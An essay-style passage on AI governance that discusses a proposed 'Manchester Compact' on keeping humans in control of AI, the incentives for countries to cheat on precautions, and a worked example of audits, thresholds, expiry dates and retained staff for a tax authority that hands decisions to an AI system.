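On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI, built on the principle that humans must always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
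2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from bad actors.

The first comes closest to what is needed against a slow loss of influence, if "going wrong" includes people becoming unnecessary to a system that works well. The second relies partly on incidents, as the American state laws do. None of the four deals directly with who may command advanced AI, although Burnham said that elected governments should shape its future.

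Burnham's immediate concerns were AI that improves itself without human direction and a recent cyberattack on the British welfare department. The domestic measures announced alongside the proposal mostly concern cyberattacks. One would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, notes that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience." A second account would help during an attack on a bank, but not if AI gradually took over decisions about who can borrow.

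The compact is still a proposal. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and will host its summit in Manchester that November. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before an earlier G20 meeting in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, so both may take some time.

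Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. According to Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026), President Donald Trump had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. A company can leave such an accord when a rival pulls ahead, which is when the accord would matter most.

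### Would those who hold back fall behind?

Precautions could backfire if only some countries take them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries give up part of AI's economic benefits to protect their people's influence and others don't, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

How serious this is depends on whether a precaution lowers a country's output by a fixed share or slows its growth. If keeping people involved costs a country 2 percent of its output each year but leaves growth unchanged, the country stays 2 percent behind its rival. If it cuts growth from 5 to 3 percent a year while the rival keeps growing at 5 percent, the rival's economy doubles in relative size in about 36 years. Retained staff and independent audits look more like the first case, at least while AI progress is moderate, while a rule that a person must approve every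 step of AI research looks more like the second.

The more demanding precautions would require countries to hold back together. Forethought accepts that each would be tempted to cheat, but argues that leaders would generally dislike an extremely fast upheaval and that spies would soon discover cheating. The countries would then face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

Suppose each of two countries gains 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gains 4 a year until its rival notices, after which both race for good. If the rival takes a year to notice, a country does better by cheating only if the chance that the contest continues from one year to the next is below a third. If the rival takes five years, cheating is better whenever that chance is below about 80 percent. Cheating would be even more tempting if a secret lead could win the contest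 outright.

Quick detection is therefore essential. New power stations and chip factories are fairly easy to see, so an agreement to limit them might hold. Forethought concedes that software improvements would be much harder to police. *Here Are The Pathways* describes a similar problem with nuclear weapons, where states have pledged to keep AI out of launch decisions but cannot verify that others comply.

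### Should good institutions expire too?

If everything can be undone, good institutions are at risk along with bad ones. In an earlier essay, Forethought notes that refusing to lock in one's values can look reckless, since a fascist regime might take over later. Suppose a constitution's protection of free elections lapses unless parliament renews it every 20 years, and each renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing. The protection then has a 77 percent chance of surviving five renewals. Madison raised a related objection to Jefferson's proposal, warning that an expiring constitution could leave a country with no government.

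The best way to decide whether a power or right should expire is to ask who gains power when it does. If an AI system's authority to set taxes lapses, the decision returns to officials whom voters can influence, so that authority should have an expiry date. The right to vote should not have one, because if it lapsed, power would pass to whoever is already in office. People can therefore protect elections, courts and a free press quite firmly while keeping most of what those institutions decide open to change.

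This rule doesn't settle every case. A ban on AI-run police, for example, also protects people's influence, but a later generation might have good reasons to relax it. A supermajority requirement would let them do so while making it harder for any one government to remove the ban. The ban would still be somewhat insecure, because any procedure for changing a good law can be used unwisely.

### A tax authority that hands decisions to AI

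Suppose a tax authority with 10,000 assessors lets an AI system assess returns, choose whom to audit and impose penalties. Revenue rises and most taxpayers get faster answers. If the system made many mistakes, people would probably notice. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after its tax authority, which had used an algorithm to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. An accurate system would give far fewer people cause to complain, so parliament would need other ways to keep control.

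| Precaution | Rule | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Each quarter an outside auditor plants 400 wrong decisions among the cases that staff review, and counts how many they catch | The planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's real ones |
| Threshold | If staff catch fewer than 80 percent in two quarters running, the AI loses its power to impose penalties | A minister lowers the threshold when staff fail |
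| Expiry date | The AI's mandate ends on 31 December 2031 unless parliament renews it | Parliament renews it inside a long budget bill |
| Retained staff | 1,500 assessors handle a random 15 percent of returns without AI | The authority cuts them to save money, or they quietly use AI |

The auditor needs this many planted errors to tell a real decline from bad luck. Staff who catch 85 percent of errors on average would score below 80 percent in fewer than 1 quarter in 100. With only 50 planted errors, that would happen in about 1 quarter in 8, and officials might soon learn to ignore low scores. If the 80 percent threshold were written into law, a minister who wanted to lower it would at least have to ask parliament.

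The number of retained staff determines whether parliament could realistically let the mandate lapse. If each experienced assessor can train three new ones a year, 1,500 people become 6,000 after one year and can exceed the original 10,000 during the second. If the authority had kept only 150, it would have 9,600 after three years. Parliament can also use the returns that people assess without AI to check the system's accuracy independently. But the human assessors would be slower and more expensive, so there would be a reason to cut them in every budget.

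All four precautions concern how the authority applies the tax law, so they would not protect the public's influence over the law itself. If the finance ministry also let an AI draft the tax code, the authority's staff could catch every planted error and still enforce rules that no member of parliament understood.
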